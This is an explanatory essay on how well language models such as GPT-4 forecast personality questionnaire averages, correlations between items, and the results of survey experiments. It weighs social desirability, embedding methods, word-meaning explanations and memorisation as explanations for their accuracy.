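The figures in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, a study of how people compare themselves with others, show how little a forecaster needs to know. Participants rated themselves on 30 traits and also rated how desirable each trait was. These are the averages for the ten traits to do with competence and effort, where higher numbers mean that the trait is more typical of the person or more desirable:

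| Trait | Average self-rating | Average desirability |
|---|---|---|
| competent | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| hard working | 5.71 | 6.54 |
| knowledgeable | 5.66 | 6.37 |
| determined | 5.66 | 6.18 |
| creative | 4.87 | 5.90 |
| lazy | 2.59 | 1.64 |
| unmotivated | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| undedicated | 2.08 | 1.63 |
| illogical | 2.02 | 1.72 |
| unintelligent | 1.63 | 1.56 |

GPT-4's forecasts correlate with the self-ratings at 0.99. A much cruder forecast, which gives all five compliments the same high number and all five insults the same low number, correlates with them at 0.98.

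Among the five insults, however, the correlation between desirability and self-rating is only 0.13. The participants considered "lazy" and "unintelligent" about equally bad, but they admitted to laziness much more readily. Predicting that difference would require knowing more about people than which traits are compliments and which are insults, but getting it right would barely change a correlation across all ten traits.

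These traits are an extreme case because each is clearly good or clearly bad. Real questionnaires contain more neutral items, which weakens the relation between desirability and item means. That relation also depends on how researchers handle reverse-worded items. In *Social desirability in personality inventories*, Bäckström and Björklund (2013) studied three Big Five questionnaires with five-point scales, each answered by between 878 and 1,698 Swedish speakers. They reversed the scores on all reverse-worded items before computing the means, so "lazy" in effect became "not lazy" and had a high mean close to that of "hard working". This removes most of the difference in means between desirable and undesirable items.

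The correlations between item means and desirability were then only 0.22 to 0.51. Bäckström and Björklund also measured desirability less directly than Pedregon did. They checked how strongly answers to an item correlated with scores on two scales designed to detect people who present themselves too favourably, rather than asking people how good the item looked. This probably explains some of the difference between their results and Pedregon's.

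TechRadar doesn't report whether Monsa and colleagues computed their 0.71 and 0.85 before or after reversal. A score of 0.71 would be considerably more impressive if they computed it after reversal.

These results don't show that people lie on questionnaires. Bou Malham and Saucier (2016), in *The conceptual link between social desirability and cultural normativity*, review studies that found correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between desirability and average self-ratings. They point out that someone who answers "Of course not" to "Are you a dishonest person?" may be flattering themselves, but is also probably honest most of the time. Statistically removing the tendency to give desirable answers usually makes personality scores worse at predicting things like job performance, so the tendency seems to contain real information about people.

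### Did GPT-4 beat a desirability rating?

GPT-4 appears to have done no better than the simple rule that people agree with what looks good. Pedregon's desirability ratings correlated at 0.86 with self-descriptions on the SNAP, the closest published match to the DSM-5 questionnaire. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with people's answers at 0.71 for the DSM-5 items and at 0.85 for the astrology items, which is about equal to the SNAP figure.

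The comparison is rough because the items and participants differed. It also puts GPT-4 at a slight disadvantage, since Pedregon had human raters and GPT-4 had no human data. But a language model can rate desirability too. In *Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language*, Leistner, Hommel and colleagues (2025) had people rate 876 German adjectives for desirability and other properties, then gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4. Its desirability ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.95.

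An older, much smaller model, which Hommel had trained specifically to rate the desirability of questionnaire items, did less well. On the adjectives missing from its training data, Leistner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65, lower than the 0.80 it had reached on unfamiliar items in Hommel's original 2023 study.

These figures give a rough estimate of how well a machine could forecast item means using only ratings of how desirable each item looks. If the machine's rating errors are unrelated to people's answers, the estimate is its agreement with human raters multiplied by those raters' agreement with the answers. This gives about 0.82 (0.95 × 0.86) with GPT-4o's figure and 0.69 (0.80 × 0.86) with the figure from Hommel's original study. GPT-4's score is between these two estimates for the DSM-5 items and slightly above both for the astrology items.

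A proper test would use the study's own items. Researchers would collect desirability ratings for them, then calculate how strongly GPT-4's forecasts correlate with the actual means once desirability has been taken into account. The formula for this partial correlation is

(r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

where r₁ is the correlation between forecasts and actual means, r₂ is the one between forecasts and desirability, and r₃ is the one between desirability and actual means. Take r₁ as 0.71, and suppose that r₃ is 0.80. If GPT-4's forecasts closely follow desirability, with an r₂ of 0.85, the result is about 0.1, and GPT-4 has contributed almost nothing of its own. If r₂ is 0.50, the result is 0.6, and GPT-4 knows a good deal that the desirability ratings leave out. Both cases are compatible with the published 0.71, and TechRadar mentions no comparison of this kind.

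There is some evidence that desirability influences GPT-4o's judgments about people. Leistner and colleagues also asked people and GPT-4o to estimate each adjective's base rate, meaning how many people it applies to. After correction for noise in the ratings, people's estimates correlated with human desirability ratings at 0.54. GPT-4o's estimates correlated with the same ratings at 0.71. Leistner and colleagues warn that the model may not distinguish an adjective's base rate from its desirability.

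That confusion could help in forecasting questionnaire answers. Pedregon's participants described themselves much more flatteringly than they described people in general, so a forecaster who overestimates how common good qualities are may still correctly predict how people describe themselves.

Some items would separate the two kinds of knowledge much better than ordinary ones. Pedregon included seven "rare virtues" and seven "common faults" from another questionnaire and found that the usual pattern did not hold for them. Bou Malham and Saucier give the example "I have never hated anyone", which sounds admirable but which few people can honestly claim. A forecaster who relied on desirability would expect most people to agree with it, but one who knew people better would not.

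Neutrally worded items could provide another test. Bäckström and Björklund had 88 psychology students rewrite Big Five items to sound less like praise or blame. The new items were less affected by desirability but formed essentially the same five factors and were about as reliable. If GPT-4 could forecast the means of items like these as well as it forecast those of the originals, desirability would no longer be a plausible explanation.

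### Why the astrology averages may have been easier

GPT-4 predicted the averages better for the astrology items, even though the astrology questionnaire was the worse of the two in most other respects. How well a questionnaire groups its items has no direct bearing on how predictable their averages are. An item about generosity can have a very predictable mean even if it is unrelated to the other fire items. The published accounts don't explain the gap, so what follows is conjecture.

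The astrology items may have differed more in desirability. Astrologers usually give each sign some virtues and some faults, so a questionnaire based on their descriptions would contain both flattering and unflattering items. Most of the DSM-5's text on personality disorders describes problems. GPT-4 did write some positive items from it, such as the one about trusting people, but if most of the others describe symptoms, most of their means will be low and close together, which makes them harder to put in the right order.

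The effect can be large enough to explain the whole gap. Suppose GPT-4 is equally good at both questionnaires, in the sense that the actual means scatter around its forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each case. If the forecasts themselves have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the DSM-5 items and 0.8 for the astrology items, and the errors are unrelated to the forecasts, the correlations are

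0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71

0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.5²) = 0.85

I chose these numbers to match the reported scores, so they show only that equal skill could produce them.

Another possibility is that people interpret everyday descriptions such as "energetic" in much the same way, while statements based on psychiatric symptoms puzzle some of them. GPT-4 may also have overestimated how many ordinary people agree with statements about symptoms, because the clinical writing it learned from is mostly about patients. Overestimating only some items would lower the correlation, but overestimating every item by the same amount would not affect it.

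The gap could also be due to chance, depending on how many items there were. A forecaster equally good at both kinds of item would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine if each questionnaire had 40 items, and about one time in a hundred if each had 100.

The order is reversed for the inter-item correlations, with 0.74 for the DSM-5 items and 0.69 for the astrology items. This difference is small and may be due to chance. If it is real, the repetitiveness of the DSM-5 items may have helped GPT-4, since it is easy to guess that answers to two statements about distrust will be correlated.

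Desirability can also contribute to these scores. Bäckström and Björklund illustrate this with two imaginary people, Jack Enhancer and Jill Fair, who are equally extraverted. Jill describes her behaviour accurately, while Jack rates himself higher whenever an item sounds good. In a group with many people like each of them, all the flattering items will correlate somewhat, whatever traits they measure, because people like Jack score higher on all of them. A forecaster could therefore get some of the correlations roughly right by sorting the items into good and bad. But desirability alone doesn't explain why "hard working" should correlate more strongly with "determined" than with "warm", so a good forecast of the correlations is probably better evidence of knowledge about personality than a good forecast of the means.

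### "Innate understanding"

The announcement on TherapyToronto concludes from the forecasts that language models have "an innate understanding of personality dynamics at a population level". The Jerusalem Post attributes this claim to Monsa, but the announcement does not present it as a quotation from her. She was more cautious when the newspaper asked what "understanding" meant, saying, "It doesn't understand by itself; it learns from statistical patterns".

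"Innate" is the less defensible of the two words. It normally describes what a creature is born with rather than what it learns, and GPT-4 learned everything it knows about people from text. Monsa agrees that the model "wasn't 'born' with psychological knowledge" but says the knowledge became natural or innate through what it learned. She seems to mean that nobody had to train GPT-4 specifically for this task, which is a reasonable but different claim.

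Whether GPT-4 "understands" personality depends partly on what the word means. If it only means the ability to predict new cases, the forecasts are evidence of some understanding, even though GPT-4 learned from statistical patterns. People also learn much of what they know about each other by noticing which traits and behaviors tend to occur together. If understanding requires grasping why a distrustful person hesitates to lend out their keys, correlations between forecast and actual answers can't show whether GPT-4 has it.

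If desirability explains most of GPT-4's success with the item means, its forecasts relied mainly on information about which qualities people admire. That would be real knowledge about people, though less than a theory of personality. Bou Malham and Saucier argue that people must know their group's norms to give the desirable answer, and they suggest calling this knowledge "social-norm intelligence". They use the phrase for people, but a language model could plausibly have learned the same norms from the millions of compliments and complaints in its training text.

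Bou Malham and Saucier report that desirability and self-descriptions are strongly related in non-Western samples too, and that people in different countries rank broad values such as benevolence and power in a similar order. Cultures differ more over which behaviours count as examples of a value. When researchers asked Mexicans to list desirable and undesirable behaviours, the list overlapped little with a standard desirability questionnaire. GPT-4's forecasts might therefore be more accurate in other countries for items about being kind than for items about what kind people do. Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that she would expect similar results for Hebrew-speaking Israelis, whom she considers very Western. According to the announcement, members of her lab are testing the method with language models in other languages.

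Monsa also claims in the announcement that language models "function as an informed evaluator of their own output". The forecast item means give this little support, because a researcher can't judge whether an item is good from its average. The forecast correlations are more relevant, because a researcher could use them to estimate a scale's internal consistency before giving the scale to anyone, and discard items that don't seem to belong.

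To predict a scale's alpha accurately, the forecast correlations would need to be at the right level as well as in the right order. If a scale's ten items correlate at 0.2 on average and every forecast is 0.2 too high, the forecasts will correlate perfectly with the actual correlations, but the forecast alpha will be 0.87 instead of 0.71.

The astrology questionnaire is a good test of Monsa's claim because its groupings failed. If the forecasts already implied that the fire items would not go together, they exposed a flaw in GPT-4's own questionnaire before the 600 people's answers did. The researchers could check this by computing each element's internal consistency from the existing forecast correlations and comparing it with the real figure. The score of 0.69 across all pairs doesn't show whether the forecasts exposed the flaw, since it could come mostly from accurate forecasts for pairs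 of items from different elements.

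## Predicting which answers go together: AI models against psychologists and laypeople

GPT-4's forecasts of the correlations between items scored 0.74 for the DSM-5 questionnaire and 0.69 for the astrology questionnaire. Those scores are hard to judge without knowing how well people would do at such a task. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) gave people and AI models the same test, using items from a different questionnaire.

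### 249 pairs of statements

The forecasters had to estimate the correlation between people's answers to pairs of statements, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". It is fairly easy to guess the sign of this correlation but not its size.

All 249 pairs came from the SAPA Personality Inventory, whose developers had collected answers from about 125,000 people. Schoenegger and colleagues chose the pairs so that a third had an actual correlation below −0.2, a third above 0.2, and the rest in between.

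The human forecasters were 254 laypeople recruited online and 272 academics in psychology and related fields, 44% of whom were graduate students. The laypeople first had to pass a short quiz on what a correlation is, while the academics could skip the lesson on correlation. Each person typically judged 30 randomly chosen pairs by moving a slider between −1 and 1.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, two of the AI models, were general-purpose language models. Both received a long prompt with instructions to reason step by step like an expert, look for reasons against their own estimate and take a deep breath, along with a reminder of a tip. Each language model estimated every correlation three times. The third model, PersonalityMap, is a neural network that only predicts correlations between questionnaire items. Its developers trained it on 992,003 pairs of items with known correlations,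 leaving out every item that appeared in the test.

| Forecaster | Average error of one person or one run | Correlation of the group's median with the actual values |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Academic experts | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 0.91 |

Most individuals predicted less accurately than the models. Schoenegger and colleagues counted a model as beating a person if its predictions were closer on more than half of the pairs that person had judged. GPT-4o beat 91% of the laypeople and 70% of the experts, Claude 3 Opus beat 98% and 86%, and PersonalityMap beat every layperson and 99% of the experts.

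### Thirty guesses against one

The last column of the table looks very different because it uses each group's median guess for every pair. Suppose the true correlation is −0.3 and five people guess −0.9, −0.6, −0.3, 0 and 0.4. Their average error is 0.38, but their median guess is exactly right because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Individual guesses correlated with the actual values at 0.68 for laypeople and 0.70 for experts. Using each group's median guesses raised these figures to 0.88 and 0.90, above both language models, even though GPT-4o beat nine in ten individual laypeople. The models gained much less from taking a median, since three runs of one model at its least random setting give nearly the same answer.

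Laypeople erred mainly in the level of their estimates, as they tended to overstate positive correlations and understate negative ones. This raised their average error but did much less to weaken the correlation between their estimates and the actual values. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that language models have a better sense of how large such correlations usually are, whereas people as a group have a better sense of which are larger than others.

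If that is right, fitting a straight line to some known correlations would correct much of the laypeople's error. By the formula used for GPT-4's item means, the typical remaining error would be 0.47 standard deviations of the actual correlations for the laypeople's medians and 0.63 for GPT-4o. A researcher who could fit such a line would therefore do better with the laypeople's medians.

The crowd was still far from perfect. About 30 laypeople judged each pair, and if their errors had been unrelated, the average of 30 guesses would have correlated with the actual values at about 0.98. The lower figure of 0.88 suggests that laypeople share some mistaken beliefs about which traits go together. A rough model treats each guess as the true correlation plus a shared error and a personal error. To reproduce the scores of 0.68 for one person and 0.88 for 30, the shared error needs about 0.26 times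 the variance of the true correlations, and the personal error about 0.90 times. The average guess of n people then correlates with the truth at

1 / √(1 + 0.26 + 0.90/n)

For three laypeople this gives 0.80, the same as Claude 3 Opus, a leading language model of 2024.

PersonalityMap's lead over the experts' median was not statistically significant, although Schoenegger and colleagues at one point in their discussion describe it as outperforming them. The groups also didn't differ significantly when the researchers checked only whether each median fell in the correct range (below −0.1, above 0.1 or in between). For a researcher who only needs to know whether two items go together, the choice of forecaster may hardly matter, except that a model is much cheaper than 30 psychologists.

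### Reasons for caution

Part of the team had an interest in the result. Schoenegger and colleagues list Spark Wave among their affiliations, and that company, which founds startups, developed PersonalityMap. The team registered its main analyses in advance and published its data, which limits how far anyone could have steered the outcome. But PersonalityMap is proprietary, and in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan object that outsiders can't easily check whether information about the test items leaked into its training. Hommel and Arslan also have an interest, because they made a rival program, SurveyBot3000.

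SurveyBot3000 did about as well as PersonalityMap on the 249 pairs. That result means little, because SurveyBot3000's training data included the SAPA answers, so the model may have memorised some of the correlations. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus may also have been trained on SAPA data, though Schoenegger and colleagues could not find the individual correlations publicly available anywhere.

The pairs were chosen for variety, which makes all the scores higher than they would be on an ordinary questionnaire, where most correlations are small and close together and so harder to rank. GPT-4o's 0.78 on these pairs is therefore not necessarily better than GPT-4's 0.74 or 0.69.

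In the study's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer argued that average error is the less informative measure. Self-reports share biases that inflate the correlations between them, and a model may have learned this inflation along with the real relationships. Schoenegger and colleagues replied in the final paper that the task was to predict the measured correlations, biases included. Their reply is fair if the purpose is to design a questionnaire, but less so if it is to find out which traits really occur together.

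The same reviewer asked whether PersonalityMap would still beat the language models if researchers used those models differently. The team ran GPT-4o 30 times per pair at a more random setting and took the median. The median's correlation with the actual values was no longer significantly lower than PersonalityMap's. Both language models are more than two years old, so a specialised program may no longer have an advantage over newer models.

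### From two sentences to one number

PersonalityMap and SurveyBot3000 both start by turning each item into a sentence vector, or embedding. Hommel and Arslan built SurveyBot3000 on a freely available language model that represents each sentence with 768 numbers. The model first assigns a list of numbers to each word or part of a word, then adjusts the list to fit the surrounding words, so "party" gets different numbers in "I am the life of the party" and "I always vote for the same party". Averaging the lists gives one vector for the sentence.

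The usual measure of how similar two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. The cosine lies between −1 and 1, like a correlation, so the simplest forecast uses it as the predicted correlation.

Here are three invented vectors with three numbers each. The first two numbers represent the topic, social life, and the third represents whether the person is outgoing or withdrawn.

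| Item | Vector | Cosine with "I am the life of the party" |
|---|---|---|
| "I am the life of the party" | (2, 2, 1) | 1 |
| "I make friends easily" | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 |
| "I keep in the background" | (2, 2, −1) | 0.78 |

People who are the life of the party rarely keep in the background, so the real correlation in the last row should be negative. The cosine is high because the sentences have the same topic, and in this example the topic takes up more of the vector than the direction does. Hommel and Arslan found the same problem with real vectors. Before further training, their model gave "I am the life of the party" a similarity of 0.32 with "I make friends easily" and 0.35 with "I keep in the background".

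Abdurahman and colleagues had a related difficulty with their earlier program, which predicted a person's answer to a new item from that person's answers to the five nearest items. They tested it on 2,749 people who had answered 100 items, hiding ten answers at a time. Its predictions correlated with the hidden answers at 0.45 on average, compared with 0.13 for a method that averaged the vectors of separate words and ignored their order. For one set of ten answers, however, the program's correlation was −0.26, while paid human judges averaged 0.57. Ten answers are too few for the exact figure to be reliable. Abdurahman and colleagues think that contradictory statements about conscientiousness caused the poor result. If a tidy person marks 5 for "I keep my desk tidy" and 1 for "I leave a mess", the two answers average 3, which is a poor prediction for any other statement about tidiness.

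Some researchers avoid the difficulty by ignoring whether correlations are positive or negative. *A tutorial on open-source large language models for behavioral science* compares cosines with the absolute size of the correlations between personality items, and reports agreement of 0.14 for a small model and 0.39 for one nearly twenty times as large. This is enough to find items on the same subject, but the method can't identify which of them should be reverse-scored.

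### Teaching a model about opposites

Hommel and Arslan trained their model further in two steps. The first step used about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether one sentence contradicts the other, follows from it or does neither. For example, the original model gave "the moon is shining" and "it is a sunny day" a similarity of 0.46. Because these sentences contradict each other, Hommel and Arslan trained the model to give −0.46 instead.

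In the invented example, such training might reduce the two topic numbers from 2 and 2 to 1 and 0, and double the direction number. "I am the life of the party" would become (1, 0, 2) and "I keep in the background" (1, 0, −2). Their cosine would be (1 − 4)/5, or −0.6.

A second weakness was that words unrelated to personality affected the similarity scores. "I often feel blue" had almost the same similarity to "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" as to "I feel that my life lacks direction", apparently because the tidiness statement also begins with "I often". To teach the model which words matter, Hommel and Arslan trained it on about 74,000 actual correlations from public survey data.

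They first tested the trained model on 87,153 pairs of items kept out of its training data. The correlations it predicted matched the actual ones with r = 0.67, compared with r = 0.19 for the original model. Adjusting for chance variation in the survey answers raised the trained model's figure to 0.71.

For a stricter test, Hommel and Arslan took 246 items from many branches of psychology and published the model's predictions before anyone had answered the questions. They then surveyed 470 Americans. Their planned checks for careless responding would have left only 136 people, so they relaxed the checks after seeing the data and kept 387. Across 30,135 pairs of items, the adjusted score was 0.59 and the model's typical error was 0.17. The score hardly changed whichever checks they used.

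The program still gave the wrong sign for 19% of the pairs it predicted to be positive and 16% of those it predicted to be negative. Correcting every wrong sign by hand would raise the unadjusted score from 0.57 to 0.68.

Scores also varied by subject, from 0.34 among items about social attitudes to 0.75 among items about work. Hommel and Arslan point out that attitude items correlate only weakly with each other, which leaves less variation to predict. Their results for Cronbach's alpha show the same effect. For 57 published scales, the predicted alphas correlated with the actual ones at 0.64. Adding 200 scales made of randomly chosen items raised this to 0.85, because sensible scales are easy to tell from random ones.

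Hommel and Arslan compare the program to a small pilot study. The positive correlations it predicts between scales are about as precise as estimates from a survey of 20 people, and the negative ones are about as precise as estimates from 80. Using it as a pilot study seems sensible, because many researchers would drop a bad item after asking 20 people, even if they wouldn't publish a finding based on so few.

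### Do the correlations come from the words?

Programs may be able to predict correlations from the sentences in a questionnaire because the sentences themselves produce the correlations. This explanation is awkward for psychologists. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues proposed it in *Predicting Survey Responses* (2014), long before ChatGPT. Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will almost certainly do the same for "Tomorrow is Tuesday", but that is no reason to infer a hidden trait behind both answers. The researchers think "I like to work here" and "I do not want to quit this job" are connected in much the same way.

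They tested the idea with two programs. One learned word meanings from newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and the other used a dictionary-like database. In surveys about leadership and motivation at work, similarity of meaning between items explained 60–86% of the variance in the response patterns. This is a serious problem for that field because, if respondents rate both whether a manager inspires people and whether employees feel inspired, a high correlation between the two ratings is poor evidence that good leadership improves motivation.

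The job example is less clear-cut than the one about Monday, because people sometimes quit jobs they like when the pay is bad or their partner has to move. The statements correlate partly because liking a job is a common reason for staying in it, which is a fact about people rather than about what the words mean.

Another, older idea is that people have beliefs about which traits go together. *Inferential Costs of Trait Centrality in Impression Formation* traces this idea to the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Renato Tagiuri, and describes how people use such beliefs to fill gaps in what they know about someone. For example, a person who knows that a colleague is organised may assume that the colleague is also punctual. If people fill gaps in the same way when they answer a questionnaire, their beliefs will help create the correlations between answers.

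In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, laypeople's median score was 0.88, which fits this suspicion well. The score may show that ordinary people, as a group, know a lot about personality. But we would also expect a high score if respondents used the same shared beliefs to answer the questions.

Arnulf and colleagues expected their theory to fail for a well-constructed personality test, whose writers deliberately avoid synonyms, and it did. Newer language models have weakened that exception. *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* (Ravenda, Preti and colleagues, 2025) compared plain cosine similarities between item embeddings with correlations from about a million people's answers to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. Within each of the five traits, agreement averaged 0.67 for one of OpenAI's embedding models. For a questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress, agreement was 0.77, perhaps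 because items about distress contain fewer opposites.

The improvement doesn't necessarily support Arnulf and colleagues. Newer models may be better at recognising synonyms, or they may have learned more about people. If anxious characters in a model's training text often sleep badly, the model could place "I worry a lot" near "I lie awake at night" even though the sentences mean different things.

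SurveyBot3000's success is still weaker evidence for the word-meaning view, because the program was trained on thousands of correlations from real people's answers. Hommel and Arslan say that this step was meant to teach it about personality structure. They also write that its predictions use nothing except the semantic information in the items, but that is true only at the moment of prediction.

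Liu (2026), in *What are we really measuring?*, takes the sceptical view further. He argues that a program with no psychological life, such as a language model, should not be able to reproduce the pattern of people's responses to a good questionnaire. Liu works for a technology company and uses the article to promote his own theory of measurement, but his argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

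A correlation can be predictable from text because it is real and people have written about it, so predictability doesn't show that a questionnaire measures words. For example, a language model can predict that taller people tend to weigh more, but height and weight are still physical measurements. Liu accepts that predictability alone doesn't make a questionnaire invalid, and asks its makers to show that it also predicts something beyond language, which is a much more reasonable demand.

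The main reply to the sceptics is that language encodes real differences between people, as the lexical hypothesis holds. *SEMbeddings* says that words partly reflect the behaviours, thoughts and emotions they describe, but that a language model cannot directly detect social, environmental or genetic reasons why two answers correlate. Ravenda and colleagues lean towards the sceptics in their conclusions, but they allow that language models may have learned real psychological knowledge from text, and say that the two explanations are compatible.

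Answers to personality questions probably correlate both because of what the words mean and because of how traits go together in people. "I am talkative" and "I talk a lot" correlate because they mean nearly the same thing. A correlation between "I am talkative" and "I like taking risks" would depend partly on human nature. The useful question is how much each explanation contributes to the correlations in a given questionnaire.

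### Evidence that could separate the two views

Word meaning can't explain why people answer the same item differently. "I talk a lot" means the same thing to Ana and Ben, so its meaning can't determine which of them agrees with it. Arnulf and colleagues accept this, and say their method can't predict a person's first answer, only how later answers will follow from it. The agreement between people's own BFI scores and their peers' ratings, which averaged 0.55, must therefore reflect something about the people. Researchers still disagree about why the items form the groups they do.

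The most direct test would use behaviour. Researchers could record how often people start conversations with strangers, speak up in meetings and arrive late, then ask the same people about these habits. If the correlations between the answers matched the similarities between the sentences more closely than the correlations between the behaviours, the sceptics would have a strong case. With large samples and repeated observation, the researchers could also test whether sentence similarity still predicts which answers go together after accounting for behaviour.

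Liu gives an example that favours the sceptics. Scores on a widely used questionnaire about avoiding unpleasant feelings, which includes the item "I'm afraid of my feelings", correlate highly with other self-reports of distress but only modestly with behavioural measures of avoidance. Wording may well be part of the reason. However, a single behavioural task is usually a noisy measure of a lasting habit, so even a good questionnaire should correlate only modestly with it.

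Comparing different kinds of program would be cheaper. Researchers could ask people to rate how close two items are in meaning, ignoring whether the behaviours tend to occur together. "I smoke" and "I drink a lot of alcohol" should get a low rating because neither implies the other. If a language model predicted the correlations much better than these ratings do, its predictions would have to draw on more than similarity of meaning. Some of that extra information might still be shared stereotypes, so this test would need to be combined with the behavioural one.

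Evidence from other languages is harder to interpret. According to *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, similarities calculated from English text also predicted the pattern of survey answers in a Norwegian sample. One possible explanation is that a good translation preserves the meaning of the items and therefore their correlations, in which case such surveys may miss real cultural differences. Another is that Norwegian and English-speaking employees may simply react to their managers in similar ways.

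*Encoding of pretrained large language models mirrors the genetic architectures* compares sentence vectors for 12 neuroticism items and six psychiatric disorders with genetic correlations, which measure how far the same genetic differences are associated with two traits. The genetic correlations between questionnaire items still depend on language, because geneticists calculate them from people's answers. If everyone treats "nervous" and "worried" as synonyms, the two items will get nearly the same answers and so appear to share nearly all their genetics. The comparisons with disorders are more informative where clinicians made the diagnoses, although clinicians also rely on what patients tell them.

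### Symptoms that occur together

The dispute has practical consequences for clinical questionnaires, which doctors use to help diagnose patients. According to the University of Cologne's *Artificial intelligence can improve psychiatric diagnosis*, Joseph Kambeitz, Kai Vogeley and their team studied four such questionnaires, covering depression, anxiety, psychosis risk and autism. They had data from more than 50,000 completed questionnaires and used the language models GPT-3, Llama and BERT to analyse the wording of the items.

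The models' associations between symptoms resembled those in the answers of patients and other respondents, even though the models worked only from the wording. Lack of drive and loss of pleasure, for example, often occur together. The university's announcement gives no accuracy figures, so the result can't be compared with the scores for personality items.

Kambeitz and Vogeley's team hopes language models will help shorten questionnaires by identifying redundant items. This should work well for near-paraphrases, but it is riskier when two items get similar vectors because the symptoms they describe often occur together. For example, a questionnaire that had dropped either its item on drive or its item on enjoyment would fail to identify the unusual patient who has lost all drive but still enjoys music.

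The models may also have learned some of these associations from psychiatry textbooks. If a manual lists lack of drive and loss of pleasure under depression, the two phrases appear together thousands of times in the articles, leaflets and websites that copy it. A model trained on this text would associate the symptoms even if the manual's grouping were partly wrong. Kambeitz worries about something similar in doctors, saying that "we know surprisingly little" about whether the wording of questionnaires triggers certain associations in them. To find out whether a model corrects or repeats such associations, researchers would have to look at symptoms that textbooks group together but patients don't report together.

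## Predicting the results of social science experiments

Forecasting an experiment differs from forecasting a questionnaire because the goal is to predict how much something changes people's answers. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, or no message, then ask everyone the same questions. The treatment effect is the average answer of a group that read a message minus that of the comparison group. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., *Nature*, July 2026) reported that GPT-4 could predict many such effects.

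The rule that people agree with what looks good doesn't help here, because both groups answer the same question and the rule gives the same forecast for each. The forecaster has to judge how the message will affect people. The direction is often easy to guess, since an argument for a petrol tax will probably make people like the tax a little more, if it changes anything. Predicting which of two arguments will work better is harder.

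Good forecasts of the averages don't guarantee a good forecast of the effect, either. Here is an invented example on a five-point scale:

| | No message | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual averages | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Forecast A | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Forecast B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

Forecast A predicts the effect exactly because it is too high by the same amount, 0.6, for both groups. Forecast B misses the effect completely, even though it is never off by more than 0.1.

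### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples from the United States. The original researchers had preregistered all of them, recording their plans before collecting data. Together, the experiments include 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

The team described an imaginary American to GPT-4, added the message and the survey question, and asked how that person would respond. They did this for a representative sample of imaginary people under each condition of an experiment. GPT-4's forecast of the effect was the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions.

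These forecasts correlated strongly with the actual effects. A working-paper version, which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues summarise in *AI Forecasting*, reported a correlation of 0.85, with slightly different counts of effects (476) and participants (105,165). It found that GPT-4 equalled or surpassed human forecasters, whereas the *Nature* version describes GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts.

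Matching a pool of people is still a high standard, because averaging removes many individual errors, as it did for the laypeople who judged pairs of personality items. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found a similar result for a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the experiment's results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

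People and GPT-4 also seem to make partly different mistakes. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* study, combining the two sets of forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Suppose each set correlates with the actual effects at 0.80, and the two sets correlate with each other at 0.80. If they vary equally, their average correlates with the effects at

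0.80 × √(2 / (1 + 0.80)) = 0.84

A correlation across many experiments can be misleading, though, if the aim is to choose between messages within one of them. Suppose two messages in one experiment have effects of 0.1 and 0.2, and two in another have effects of 0.8 and 0.9. A forecaster who predicts 0.2 and 0.1 for the first pair and 0.9 and 0.8 for the second picks the worse message both times, but still gets a correlation of 0.96 by predicting which experiment has larger effects.

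A megastudy is a very large experiment that compares many ways of achieving the same thing, such as persuading people to get vaccinated. Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 15 megastudies, with 606 effects, and found that GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results than in the main archive. Pooled expert forecasters did about as well as GPT-4, so megastudies may be harder to predict. When every message has the same purpose, the real differences between their effects are often small, and chance variation among the participants hides some of those differences.

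### Could GPT-4 have remembered the results?

GPT-4's training data might have included reports of some of the 70 experiments, so a high correlation could come from memorisation. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore looked separately at the studies that had not been published or posted publicly by the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The correlation remained high for these studies, so memorised results can't explain most of GPT-4's success.

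Monsa, Zohar and Arzy guarded against memorisation by using newly written items, and TechRadar reports that GPT-4 made its forecasts months before anyone answered the questionnaires. That timing is a stronger safeguard than a training cutoff date, because no results existed to leak. With finished experiments, researchers have to trust that the developer reported the cutoff correctly and that no early draft or conference talk reached the training text. However, GPT-4 wrote the personality items itself, which may have made its task easier than predicting the results of experiments designed by other people.

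Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, applied the cutoff test to much newer models. She looked for economics studies whose results first became public in 2026, and gave the models only the preregistered plans, with no web search. She also asked them to flag any results they remembered. They flagged none for the 39 papers that passed her checks, but they did recognise some results from papers she had excluded because earlier findings were already public. Memorisation is therefore a real danger in this kind of research, and a reason to be suspicious of tests on famous old experiments.

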